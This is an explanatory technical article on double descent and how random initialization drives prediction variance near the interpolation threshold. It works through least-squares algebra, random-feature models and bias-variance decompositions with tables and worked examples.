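# Double descent and sensitivity to random initialization near the interpolation threshold

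## Background: fitting the data exactly, double descent and random seeds

Double descent is a pattern in which a machine-learning model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows. The peak comes near the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly. Near that size, two neural networks that differ only in their random starting values can also make very different predictions. Smaller networks and much larger ones are usually more consistent.

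A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. Training starts from random values (the random initialization) and changes the parameters step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Training error is the error on the full set of training examples, and test error is the error on examples that the experimenter kept out of training. Below, n is the number of training examples and p is the number of trainable parameters.

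A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a computer generates. In a training run, the seed determines the initialization and, unless the experimenter holds them constant, the order of the data and any random changes to the inputs (data augmentation). Changing only the seed produces a different trained network.

A network with enough parameters can reach zero or nearly zero training error. Researchers call this interpolation, because the fitted function then passes through every training point. The interpolation threshold is the model size, data size or training time at which a training procedure first reaches this error.

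### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Suppose the label y of an input x is a true value f(x) plus random noise with variance σ², and write g(x) for the trained model's prediction. The average squared error then splits exactly:

E[(y − g(x))²] = (E[g(x)] − f(x))² + Var[g(x)] + σ²

The squared bias, (E[g(x)] − f(x))², measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. The variance, Var[g(x)], measures how much the predictions of individual trained models vary around that average. The irreducible noise, σ², would remain even if a model predicted f(x) exactly.

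*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives this formula for an average over random training sets. It also holds for an average over both training sets and seeds, which is more useful for neural networks because both affect the prediction. Sampling variance comes from which examples end up in the training set. Seed variance is the variance of the prediction on a fixed input across runs with the same training data but different seeds. It is easy to overlook because the average prediction can be accurate even when individual runs are not. If the true value is 5 and two seeds give 1 and 9, the bias is zero, but each run is off by 4.

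In classical statistics, the formula is used to explain how large a model should be. A very small model cannot represent the pattern in the data, so its bias is high. As p grows, bias falls and variance rises, because a flexible model also fits the random quirks of its training sample. Test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve, with the best model at the bottom. On this view, a model with zero training error is too large. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook as saying that such a model "will typically generalize poorly". Yet practitioners routinely train large networks to near-zero training error, and these networks often perform very well on new data.

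### The second descent

Fitting polynomials is enough to produce the whole double descent curve. *Double Descent* (Trefethen, 2026) samples the function tanh(10x), a smooth step, at 51 evenly spaced points and fits polynomials of every degree up to 100. The fit improves over the lowest degrees. Then the polynomials begin to swing wildly between the sample points, a problem known since 1901, and the largest error passes ten million at degree 50. A polynomial of degree 50 has 51 coefficients, one per data point, so exactly one goes through all the points. Above degree 50, infinitely many do. The software picks one by a rule that favors small coefficients, and the error drops again. The data contain no noise, and Trefethen notes that rounding error is not a cause either. The error does not shrink to zero at high degree, so the second descent improves on the peak but does not guarantee a good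 fit.

Belkin and colleagues found the same shape in models used in practice and named it "double descent". Their cleanest case is a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial values while the second is trained. They fitted such models to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Test error followed the classical U at first, then peaked at p = n = 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features, accuracy improved dramatically and exceeded that of the best model in the classical range. The limiting model with infinitely many features did better than any finite one.

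Their explanation depends on which exact fit the training procedure selects. A larger family of functions contains more functions that fit the data, including smoother ones with smaller coefficients. In the digit experiment, the size of the coefficients peaked at the threshold along with the test error, then fell. They also fitted ten data points with 40 random features and again with 4,000. Both curves pass through every point, but the larger model's curve is visibly smoother, and the suitably scaled size of its coefficient vector is about 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model.

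Belkin and colleagues also found the curve in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and in ordinary two-layer networks with all weights trained. For the networks, they used 4,000 digit images and averaged five runs. Below the threshold, they started each larger network from the weights of a smaller one, because training there is sensitive to initialization. When they instead used fresh random weights at every size, the curve was noisier but still clearly showed double descent.

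Belkin and colleagues attribute the fact that so few people had noticed double descent largely to common practices. Classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used richer models almost always added regularization, which discourages extreme fits and so flattens the peak. People who train neural networks commonly stop when the error on held-out data stops improving, often before the network interpolates. The peak is also narrow, so an experimenter who tries only a few widely spaced model sizes may miss it.

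Double descent had been observed before Belkin and colleagues described it. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the curve back to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial data and a linear classifier. Opper and colleagues proved a first theoretical result in 1990, and in 2000 Duin published curves on real data that look much like the modern ones. The physicists among these researchers plotted error against the ratio n/p because the effect depends on the amount of data relative to the size of the model. Loog and colleagues also note that it depends on the training objective, since some classifiers, including the linear support vector machine, showed no peak in the same early studies. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates the phenomenon to Opper's work and shows that a linear model and a modern image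 network produce similar curves. Belkin and colleagues showed how broad the pattern is and connected it to current practice.

### Where the threshold lies

In linear regression, each training example gives one equation and each parameter is one unknown, so an exact fit generally becomes possible at the threshold p = n. A classifier with several classes has one output per class, so each example gives as many equations as there are classes. Belkin and colleagues trained a network on 4,000 MNIST images with ten classes, and the threshold appeared at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. By the same rule, they estimated that a network for ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might need a billion parameters to reach the threshold, more than many image networks of the time had.

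For deep networks the count is only a rough guide. The same architecture may interpolate after long training and fail to after short training, or may fit clean labels and fail on corrupted ones. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore measure capacity by what a training procedure achieves. The effective model complexity of a procedure T, on data from a distribution D, is the largest number of examples that T can fit with an average training error of at most ε:

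EMC(T) = max { n : E[training error of T on n examples from D] ≤ ε }

They set ε to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. The "procedure" includes the architecture, optimizer, training time and any augmentation, so changing any of these can move the threshold even if p stays the same.

They hypothesize that any change that raises EMC lowers test error when EMC is well below or well above n, but may lower or raise test error when EMC is close to n. They admit that the hypothesis is informal, because they have no principled way to choose ε and no formula for the width of the critical interval.

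The main test varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In this test, 15% of the training images had a random wrong label, training ran for 4,000 passes through the data, and the experiment was repeated five times with different random initializations. Test error peaked at the threshold where the networks first reached near-zero training error. Data augmentation and more label noise both make the training set harder to fit. Adding either moved the threshold to larger networks and the peak moved with it, which a fixed property of the architecture could not explain.

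A similar pattern appeared as training time increased. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large network fell, rose around the time it began to interpolate, and fell again with further training. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so it was better to stop early. Networks too small to interpolate kept improving.

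Label noise makes all of this stronger. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the error curve of the ResNets showed a plateau near the threshold, and added noise turned the plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a peak appeared even with clean labels. Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause is misspecification, a mismatch between the true pattern and the functions the model can easily express. They argue that if a deterministic rule scrambled some labels and was too intricate for the network to learn, training would go exactly as it does with random errors, even though the labels contained no true randomness. Trefethen's polynomial, which has a very large peak and no noise, is consistent with this explanation.

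Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, challenge the use of raw parameter counts as the horizontal axis for these curves. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, repeat that p may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) reports that, under its own measure, the second descent remained for random forests but was much less obvious for neural networks and gradient boosting, because their measured complexity eventually fell as the models gained capacity. The objection bears on whether models past the peak should be called "more complex", but it does not change the measured errors, which are still higher for a network near the threshold than for a somewhat smaller one or a much larger one.

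### What a poor match means

In double descent, test error peaks when a network has about enough capacity to fit its training data exactly, rather than when it is far too small or far too large.

A network far below the threshold cannot fit individual errors in the labels. Each parameter has to help fit many examples at once, and the errors partly cancel. Far above the threshold, very many settings of the parameters fit the data exactly, and training tends to find one that fits the errors locally and still predicts reasonably elsewhere. Nakkiran and colleagues' intuition is that near the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training set, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels destroys its global structure. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post by one of the co-authors on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of a polynomial of degree 1,000 that tracks the true curve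 quite closely, and recommends going "all in" over "barely overfitting".

Two later results support placing the problem near the interpolation threshold. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes a simplified, mathematically solvable network and calculates how much data it takes before the training loss has a single global minimum. The peak in test error appears to fall at that point. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses measurements to estimate how much information language models of various sizes can hold, and compares that with the information in their training sets. Performance on new text got worse as dataset size neared model capacity, and improved rapidly once the data exceeded it.

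In linear regression with fixed features, the seed does not matter at p = n, because only one model fits the data exactly and every run that trains to convergence reaches it. In a random-feature model, the seed determines the features, so each seed has its own single exact fit, and each of these fits is fragile. Something similar can happen in a fully trained network, where the starting weights influence which features develop. The algebra of least squares shows how a model with barely enough parameters to fit the data magnifies such differences. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the peak has been rigorously characterized in linear and random-feature models, but a full theory for nonlinear deep networks is still elusive.

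### How more data can make a network worse

Because the threshold depends on n, a fixed network can cross it when the number of training examples changes. Consider a ten-class network with 100,000 parameters, using the rough rule above. With 4,000 examples, the threshold is near 40,000 parameters, and the network is well past it. With 10,000 examples, the threshold is near 100,000, and the network is at the peak. With 100,000 examples, the threshold is near 1,000,000, and the network is far below it and away from the peak again.

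*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyzes this for a linear model with p = 1,000 parameters and slightly noisy labels. As examples are added, test error falls, then rises to a peak at n = 1,000, and falls from then on. Nakkiran's approximate formula gives an excess error (test error minus the noise floor) of about 0.19 with 900 examples and about 1.0 with 990, which is no better than always predicting zero. Bias shrinks throughout, so the rise in error comes entirely from variance.

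Deep networks can show a milder form of the same behavior. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate German into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 sentence pairs. More data generally lowered the curve of error against model size, but also shifted it toward larger models. At some intermediate model sizes, the shift outweighed the gain, and the network trained on 4.5 times as much data translated worse. For image networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found a range of model sizes where four times as much data didn't improve performance. Outside the critical range more data helped, and they saw no case in which it hurt when they stopped training at the best moment.

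### Three things that can vary between runs

Two training runs can differ in their predicted function, their predicted classes or their overall test score, and they can differ in one of these but match in another.

The predicted function is the full numerical output for every input, for instance a probability for each class. Seed variance, as defined above, refers to variation in this function. The predicted class is only the label with the highest probability. If one run gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the functions differ but the predicted class is the same. The test score summarizes thousands of predictions in one number, so two networks can have the same score but make different mistakes. If each classifies 90% of 10,000 test images correctly, they may make the same 1,000 mistakes, or they may make entirely different ones and disagree on 2,000 images.

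An experiment by Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, shows how much the choice between classification error and loss matters. They trained small image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, with eight seeds at each width. The images and corrupted labels were identical across seeds, so only the initialization and batch order varied. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, both the classification error and the test loss of individual runs peaked near the threshold. They then replaced every label at random. No network can do better than chance on this task, so the classification error should be about 90% at every width. The loss still peaked sharply, averaging 8.66 at one width near the threshold, compared with 2.30 for a network that gives each class a probability of one tenth. The networks near the threshold were confidently wrong, which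 cross-entropy loss penalizes heavily, while classification error doesn't measure confidence.

Average test error can therefore peak even when individual runs have similar scores. For squared error, seed variance adds to the expected error of every run, as in the example of the predictions 1 and 9, where both runs are equally bad. Averaged over a large test set, such errors can give nearly the same score for every seed even though the predictions on any particular input are far apart.

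## Least squares worked through: why a barely sufficient model amplifies randomness

A linear model takes a list of numbers describing an input (its features), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error on the training examples. Suppose there are two training examples, with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and both have the label 1. The weights (1, 0) fit both exactly. If an error raises the second label to 1.1, the labels differ by 0.1. The examples differ only by 0.1 in the second feature, so the second weight has to account for the whole difference between the labels, and it rises from 0 to 1. For a test input with features (0, 1), the prediction also rises from 0 to 1, which is ten times the error in the label.

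A smaller model and a larger one are both less sensitive to the same label error. With only the first feature, the two examples are identical, so the model cannot fit both labels. Its single weight is the average of the labels, which the error changes by 0.05. With a third feature, equal to 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, many exact fits exist. The fit with the smallest weights uses the third feature to distinguish the examples, and the error moves its weight vector by a distance of 0.07, compared with 1 in the two-feature model.

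### Dividing by small singular values

For the general case, put the features of the n training examples into a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and the labels into a vector y. The singular value decomposition writes X as a sum of simple pieces:

X = Σ sₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each vₖ is a direction in the space of features, each uₖ is a matching pattern across the training examples, and the singular value sₖ measures how strongly the training examples vary along vₖ. The least-squares weights are

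w = Σ (uₖ · y / sₖ) vₖ

where the sum runs over the nonzero singular values. Below the threshold, this is the ordinary least-squares solution. Above it, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, the formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove that gradient descent also ends there if it starts with all weights at zero and takes small enough steps.

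The formula amplifies label errors when it divides by a small sₖ, which happens in directions where the training data vary only a little. In the two-feature example, the smaller singular value is about 0.07, so the formula multiplies the matching part of any label error by about 14. A singular value of exactly zero causes no amplification, because the formula skips directions in which the training data do not vary at all.

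Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, use this decomposition to identify what a peak requires. They write each label as the prediction of the best possible linear model plus a residual e, the part that even this model gets wrong. For a test input with features x, the error that comes from the residuals is

Σ (1/sₖ) (x · vₖ) (uₖ · e)

This sum becomes very large only if some singular value is small but nonzero, the residuals have a sizable component along the matching uₖ, and the test input has a sizable component along the matching vₖ. The model then extrapolates in a direction that the training data barely cover, using a weight that mostly reflects errors.

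Small singular values are most likely when p is close to n, and Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by adding the examples one at a time. The first example points in some direction in feature space. The second partly overlaps with the first, and only the rest of it adds information about a new direction. As n approaches p, few unexplored directions remain. When n reaches p, the last example alone has to cover the one remaining direction, and a random example is unlikely to point strongly that way. If n keeps growing, further examples fill in the weakly covered directions. If p is much larger than n, almost every example points mostly in a new direction.

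Suppose there are n examples with p features each, and every feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of an example's feature vector is p on average. The part of that vector orthogonal to the feature vectors of the other n − 1 examples has an average squared length of p − n + 1. With 100 examples, that is 901 out of 1,000 when there are 1,000 features, but only 1 out of 100 when there are 100 features.

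For large matrices, a standard result from random matrix theory is that the smallest nonzero singular value is close to |√p − √n|. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) uses an equivalent result to explain why overfitting is worst at p = n. With n = 100, the formula gives about 2.9 for p = 50, 4.1 for p = 200 and 21.6 for p = 1,000. It gives zero for p = 100, but the value for an actual matrix is small and positive.

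### How large the variance gets

Adding independent noise with variance 1 to each training label shifts the weights. If the test input has Gaussian features of the same kind, the resulting variance of the prediction equals the average squared length of that shift.

Above the threshold, this average is a sum with one term per training example. Each term is 1 divided by the squared length of the part of the example that does not overlap with the others. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, show that such a term averages 1/(p − n − 1), so n of them add up to n/(p − n − 1). Below the threshold, the same argument applies to the columns of X, with one term per feature and an average of 1/(n − p − 1) for each. Altogether:

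- Variance = p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2
- Variance = n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2
- Variance is infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1

For 100 training examples, this gives:

| Parameters p | Calculation | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 90/9 | 10 |
| 98 | 98/1 | 98 |
| 99 to 101 | – | infinite |
| 102 | 100/1 | 100 |
| 110 | 100/9 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 100/99 | 1.01 |
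| 1,000 | 100/899 | 0.11 |

At p = 100, each fit has finite weights, and many fits are only moderately bad. The variance is still infinite because the training examples occasionally produce an extremely small singular value, and these rare draws are so bad that the average over all draws has no finite limit.

The variance falls on the right-hand side of the table because the minimum-norm solution can spread the same fit over more features, which shrinks the weights. The weights also shrank in the digit experiment of Belkin and colleagues. Hastie and colleagues show that when n and p are both large, the variance depends only on the ratio γ = p/n. It approaches γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and 1/(γ − 1) above it. For p = 90 and n = 100, the limit is 9 and the exact value is 10.

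*Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) presents the Gaussian result as a well-known theorem, but notes that independent Gaussian features amount to white noise and often have little practical use. The peak does not require such features. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (Holzmüller, 2020) proves that noise of variance 1 adds an expected error of at least n/(p + 1 − n) when p ≥ n, and at least p/(n + 1 − p) when p ≤ n. With 100 examples and 100 features, the minimum is therefore 100. The proof needs mild conditions, chiefly that the feature matrix almost always has full rank, meaning that no example or feature is redundant. The features may depend on one another, as powers of a single variable do. They may also come from random deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, provided that the inputs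 have a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, no choice of features can bring the error that noise adds to unpenalized least squares below these bounds, which are highest near the threshold.

According to *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026), the curve has a single peak at p = n when features vary equally in all directions, but it can have several when the feature matrix has a particular structure of zeros.

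### A peak without label noise

So far the residuals have been random noise, but the algebra works for anything that the model cannot express. Belkin, Hsu and Xu show this with a true relationship that involves D features, of which the model uses only p. If the features are independent, the omitted ones act exactly like extra noise. Writing σ² for the variance of the real noise, B for the summed squares of the true weights on the features in use and C for the same sum over the omitted features, the expected squared error on a new label is

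- (C + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2
- B × (1 − n/p) + (C + σ²) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2

The paper's illustration has 100 features and 40 training examples, with true squared weights that sum to 1 and σ² of only 0.04. The model uses a random subset of the features. By the paper's formula, the expected error is 1.04 with no features, 1.7 with 20, and 25.7 with 38, just below the threshold. The omitted features account for about 24 of this error, and the noise for less than 2. With all 100 features the error is 0.67, the lowest point on the curve. If the features are instead added in order of usefulness, the best model has no more features than training examples, as in classical statistics. The second descent is therefore most valuable when nobody knows in advance which features matter.

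Schaeffer and colleagues tested their three conditions by removing them one at a time. They fitted ordinary linear regression to public datasets on life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes, and varied the number of training examples. On each dataset, the test error spiked at n = p, where the smallest nonzero singular value was also lowest.

Each of three changes removed the peak on its own, both in the three real datasets and in a synthetic one. The first deleted all singular values below a cutoff, which has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. The second stopped the test inputs from varying along the directions in which the training data varied least. The third fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and replaced every label with that model's prediction, so that a perfect linear fit existed and the residuals were zero.

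As Schaeffer and colleagues note, the residuals can be entirely deterministic, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of the peak by misspecification.

### Initialization as a starting point

None of the variance so far comes from the seed. Initialization can enter in two ways, and they have opposite effects near the threshold.

The more obvious way is through the weights from which gradient descent starts. At every step, the change in the weights is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors. If a direction in weight space is perpendicular to all of these vectors, gradient descent never moves the weights along it. Advani and Saxe call the set of such directions the "frozen subspace". Starting from w₀, training therefore ends at

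w = (minimum-norm solution) + (part of w₀ perpendicular to all training examples)

At or below the threshold, the training examples generally cover every direction, so the second term is zero and all starting points lead to the same weights. Above the threshold, the examples cover only n of the p directions. Zhao notes that a random set of n directions captures, on average, a fraction n/p of any vector's squared length. Training therefore leaves an average fraction 1 − n/p of the initial weights' squared length unchanged.

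Let V₀ be the variance of the untrained model's prediction across seeds. After full training, the starting point contributes V₀ × (1 − n/p) to the variance across seeds. With V₀ held constant and 100 training examples, this is zero at p = 100, 0.09 V₀ at p = 110, 0.5 V₀ at p = 200 and 0.9 V₀ at p = 1,000. This contribution is smallest at the double descent peak and grows as p increases beyond it, so it cannot cause the peak.

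Stopping before convergence does not change this conclusion. Advani and Saxe solve the training dynamics exactly and show that the influence of the starting weights along each direction shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the squared singular value. Near the threshold this decay is very slow along some directions, so part of the starting weights may remain when training stops, but the factor multiplying them starts at 1 and only falls. In contrast, the effect of label noise on the weights grows during training toward a limit proportional to 1/sₖ.

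Far above the threshold, the leftover initial weights can still raise test error. Advani and Saxe therefore recommend small initial weights when data are scarce relative to model size. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that gradually shrinks the weights in the frozen directions. In tests on linear networks with more parameters than the data could determine, the algorithm's test error did not depend on the size of the initial weights, while that of ordinary gradient descent did.

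### Initialization as the source of the features

In a random-feature model, the seed determines the first layer and therefore the features. Something similar holds for very wide neural networks whose weights barely move during training. Their output is approximately linear in the changes to their weights, so training them is close to linear regression. The features of an input are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at initialization. Hastie and colleagues point out that these features are random because the initialization is random. Two seeds therefore give different matrices X for the same training inputs, with different small singular values.

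The smallest possible case needs one training example with label y, no noise, and p features. Across seeds, let each feature of the training input be an independent standard normal draw, and call the resulting vector a. The test input has a feature vector b, also made of standard normal draws. Each feature at the test input has correlation r with the same feature at the training input, so similar inputs have r close to 1. This means that

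b = r a + √(1 − r²) c

where c is another vector of independent standard normal draws. The minimum-norm weights that fit the example are w = y a/‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. The prediction at the test input is then

b · w = y r + y √(1 − r²) (a · c)/‖a‖²

For p ≥ 2, the first term is the average prediction over seeds, and it doesn't depend on p. The second term varies from seed to seed. For a given a, its variance is y²(1 − r²)/‖a‖². The average of 1/‖a‖² over seeds is 1/(p − 2) when p is at least 3, and infinite when p is 1 or 2. Therefore

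Seed variance = y²(1 − r²)/(p − 2)

Suppose y = 1 and r = 0.8. With 3 features, the variance is 0.36, so predictions typically differ from their average of 0.8 by about 0.6. With 12 features, the typical deviation is 0.19, and with 102 it is 0.06.

The case p = 1 illustrates the problem at the threshold. The model has one weight, y/a, and fits its one example exactly. Suppose the label is y = 1. If one seed gives a = 1 and c = 1, the weight is 1, the test feature is b = 1.4, and the prediction is 1.4. If another seed gives a = 0.01 and c = 1, the weight is 100, the test feature is about 0.61, and the prediction is about 61. Both models have zero training error, and the label has no noise. A near-zero feature is the one-example version of a small singular value. Extra features help because they are unlikely to all be near zero at once.

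The same calculation works for n examples. We first assume that the features of different inputs, including the test input, are independent (r = 0 for every pair). The labels are arbitrary fixed numbers. Above the threshold, the seed variance is the sum of the squared labels divided by p − n − 1. Below the threshold, it is the mean squared label times p/(n − p − 1). If the squared labels sum to n, as they do when every label is +1 or −1, these become n/(p − n − 1) and p/(n − p − 1). These are the formulas behind the table above, so with 100 examples the seed variance is again 10 at p = 90, 100 at p = 102 and 0.11 at p = 1,000. This time the labels contain no noise and the training data never change, so all of the variance comes from the seed.

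The labels can play the part of noise because features drawn independently for each input carry no information about the target. Real inputs resemble one another, and Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, provide what is needed to include this. They keep the training data fixed and let only the Gaussian features vary. Let K be the matrix of feature correlations between training inputs and k the vector of correlations between the test input and each training input. Combining their formula for the variance with the average used by Belkin, Hsu and Xu gives, for p ≥ n + 2,

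Seed variance = (yᵀK⁻¹y) × (1 − kᵀK⁻¹k) / (p − n − 1)

With one example, this reduces to the formula above. The first factor is large when similar training inputs have very different labels. The second is the share of the test input's features that the training inputs do not determine, and it is zero if the test input is a training input. Neither factor depends on p. Above the threshold, correlations between inputs can raise or lower the seed variance overall, but the variance still falls in proportion to 1/(p − n − 1).

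Jacot and colleagues also prove that, without a ridge penalty, for every p above the threshold, the average prediction over seeds equals the prediction of the model with infinitely many features. For a given training set, the second descent in this model is therefore due entirely to falling seed variance.

In one experiment, they took four points from a noiseless sine curve and redrew the random features 500 times at each model size. With four features and no ridge penalty, every fitted curve passed through all four points, but the curves swung so widely between them that the variance became very large. With 100 features, the curves nearly coincided. In another experiment, they used 100 MNIST images of sevens and nines, labeled +1 and −1, and a negligible ridge penalty. Both the test error and the variance across redrawn features peaked at p = 100 features.

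The sine curve meets Schaeffer and colleagues' conditions even without noise. A finite set of random features generally cannot express the target exactly, so each seed leaves a different residual. Near the threshold, each seed also produces different small singular values, which magnify that residual.

These formulas describe training that has fully converged, and convergence is slowest where the variance is highest. Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, trained random-feature models on image datasets with various learning rates, batch sizes and feature scales. The peak was weak or absent whenever the training loss at p = n remained too high. In those cases gradient descent had not yet fitted the directions with the smallest singular values, so it had not magnified the errors along them. When they trained ten times longer, up to 10,000 passes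 through the data, the peak returned. They reported consistent results for two-layer networks with all weights trained.

The algebra applies less directly to networks whose weights move far from their initial values, because their features change during training and no longer depend on the seed alone. Hastie and colleagues caution that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolating model behaves.

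## Exact results for random-feature models: which source of randomness causes the peak

In the calculations above, label noise and randomly drawn features each produced the same peak on their own. A real training run combines random initialization, a random sample of inputs and any label noise. In 2020, three groups calculated how much each contributes in models that include all three. Their mathematics agrees, but they describe the cause of the peak differently.

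### A network with a frozen first layer

The standard model for this question is the random-feature model, which Belkin and colleagues fitted to handwritten digits. For an input x made of d numbers, the prediction is

g(x) = Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x / √d)

where the sum runs over p hidden units. Each vector wᵢ contains d independent standard normal draws and never changes. The function φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh. Training adjusts only the p weights aᵢ, by least squares with a ridge penalty, a term that penalizes large weights. Most of the results below concern the limit in which this penalty shrinks to zero.

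d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, chose this model partly because p and d can vary separately. In ordinary linear regression, a new parameter requires a new input feature, so the model cannot grow unless the data change too.

The frozen layer stands in for initialization because of lazy training, in which the weights of a very wide network barely move and the network behaves like linear regression on features determined by its initial weights. d'Ascoli and colleagues also assume that the untrained network outputs roughly zero. This removes the starting point's contribution, V₀ × (1 − n/p), so the seed affects the trained network only through the features.

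The training inputs are independent standard normal draws, and each label is a linear function of the input plus random noise. Assuming a linear target is not very restrictive, because when n, p and d grow in proportion, the model cannot learn any nonlinear part of a target, and that part acts as additional label noise.

### Averaging out one source at a time

d'Ascoli and colleagues split the test error in a fixed order. Let P stand for the random first layer, X for the training inputs and ε for the label noise. Write E for an average and Var for a variance, with subscripts for whatever is being redrawn. The four terms, each averaged over test inputs, are

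- Noise variance = E over X and P of Var_ε[g]
- Initialization variance = E over X of Var_P[E_ε g]
- Sampling variance = Var_X[E_{P,ε} g]
- Squared bias = (E_{P,X,ε} g − f)²

The first term measures how much the prediction changes when only the label noise changes. The second measures how much the prediction still varies between first layers after averaging over the label noise. The third measures how much it still varies between samples of inputs after averaging over first layers as well. The bias is the error that remains after all the averaging.

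As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the noise and initialization variances go to infinity at p = n. Close to the threshold they grow like 1/(p/n − 1), so moving from p = 1.1n to p = 1.01n makes them about ten times larger. The sampling variance and the bias stay finite. Each has a kink at p = n and is constant beyond it, so the second descent comes entirely from the noise and initialization variances. As p/n goes to infinity, the initialization variance shrinks to zero in proportion to n/p. Some noise variance remains, because even a model with infinitely many features fits the errors in its training labels.

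d'Ascoli and colleagues explain the two divergences by two kinds of noise that the model overfits at p = n. One is the random noise in the labels. The other is deterministic and comes from the nonlinear function φ, which puts into the features a component that the model cannot use to express the target. This second kind plays the part of the residuals in the least-squares algebra above. With more features, both kinds spread over many weights and largely average out.

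The split also explains why Mei and Montanari, who first solved this model exactly, found that both the bias and the variance go to infinity at the threshold. They averaged only over label noise when they computed the bias, so their "bias" included the variation between first layers as well as the error from what the model cannot represent. After d'Ascoli and colleagues separated the two, the remaining bias was finite.

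These formulas come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but they very closely matched simulations with inputs of only 200 dimensions. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues later justified the results rigorously in *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners* (2022).

### Two answers from the law of total variance

On this account, initialization and label noise cause the peak, and the sample of inputs does not. But the answer depends on the order of the averaging. A small invented example shows why. Suppose there are only two possible seeds and two possible training sets, all equally likely, and the prediction for some test input is as follows:

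| | Training set A | Training set B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Seed 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The four predictions have a variance of 21. If we average over seeds first, the averages for the two training sets are 7 and 3, which have a variance of 4, so the training data seem to account for 4 and the seed for the other 17. If we average over training sets first, the averages for the two seeds are 6 and 4, which have a variance of 1, so the seed seems to account for 1 and the training data for the other 20.

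Both calculations are correct applications of the law of total variance. If D stands for the training data (inputs and labels together), the two versions are

Var[g] = Var_D(E_P[g]) + E_D(Var_P[g])

Var[g] = Var_P(E_D[g]) + E_P(Var_D[g])

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that this ambiguity matters at the threshold. In the random-feature model, the second term of each version goes to infinity at p = n and the first does not. Neal and colleagues, who measured variance in trained networks, had used the first version and called its terms the variance due to sampling and the variance due to optimization. Under those names, the seed causes double descent, but the training data would be the cause if the second version's terms were named the same way.

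### Interaction variance

Adlam and Pennington avoid the choice of order by giving the overlap its own term:

- V_P = Var_P(E_D[g])
- V_D = Var_D(E_P[g])
- V_PD = Var[g] − V_P − V_D

V_P is the variance due to initialization after averaging predictions over training sets. V_D is the variance due to the training data after averaging predictions over seeds. V_PD is the interaction variance, which the two sources explain only in combination. In the example, V_P = 1, V_D = 4 and V_PD = 16. The interaction is large because the effect of the seed reverses between training sets, with seed 1 giving the higher prediction when trained on A and the lower one when trained on B.

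The same idea works for any number of sources. Adlam and Pennington require that the variance explained by any group of sources equal the sum of the terms for all combinations within that group, and they prove that only one split meets this condition. Statisticians have long used such splits under the name analysis of variance, or ANOVA. With P, X and ε as separate sources, there are seven terms. Two of them, V_ε and V_Pε, are zero in the random-feature model, which leaves

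Var[g] = V_P + V_X + V_PX + V_Xε + V_PXε

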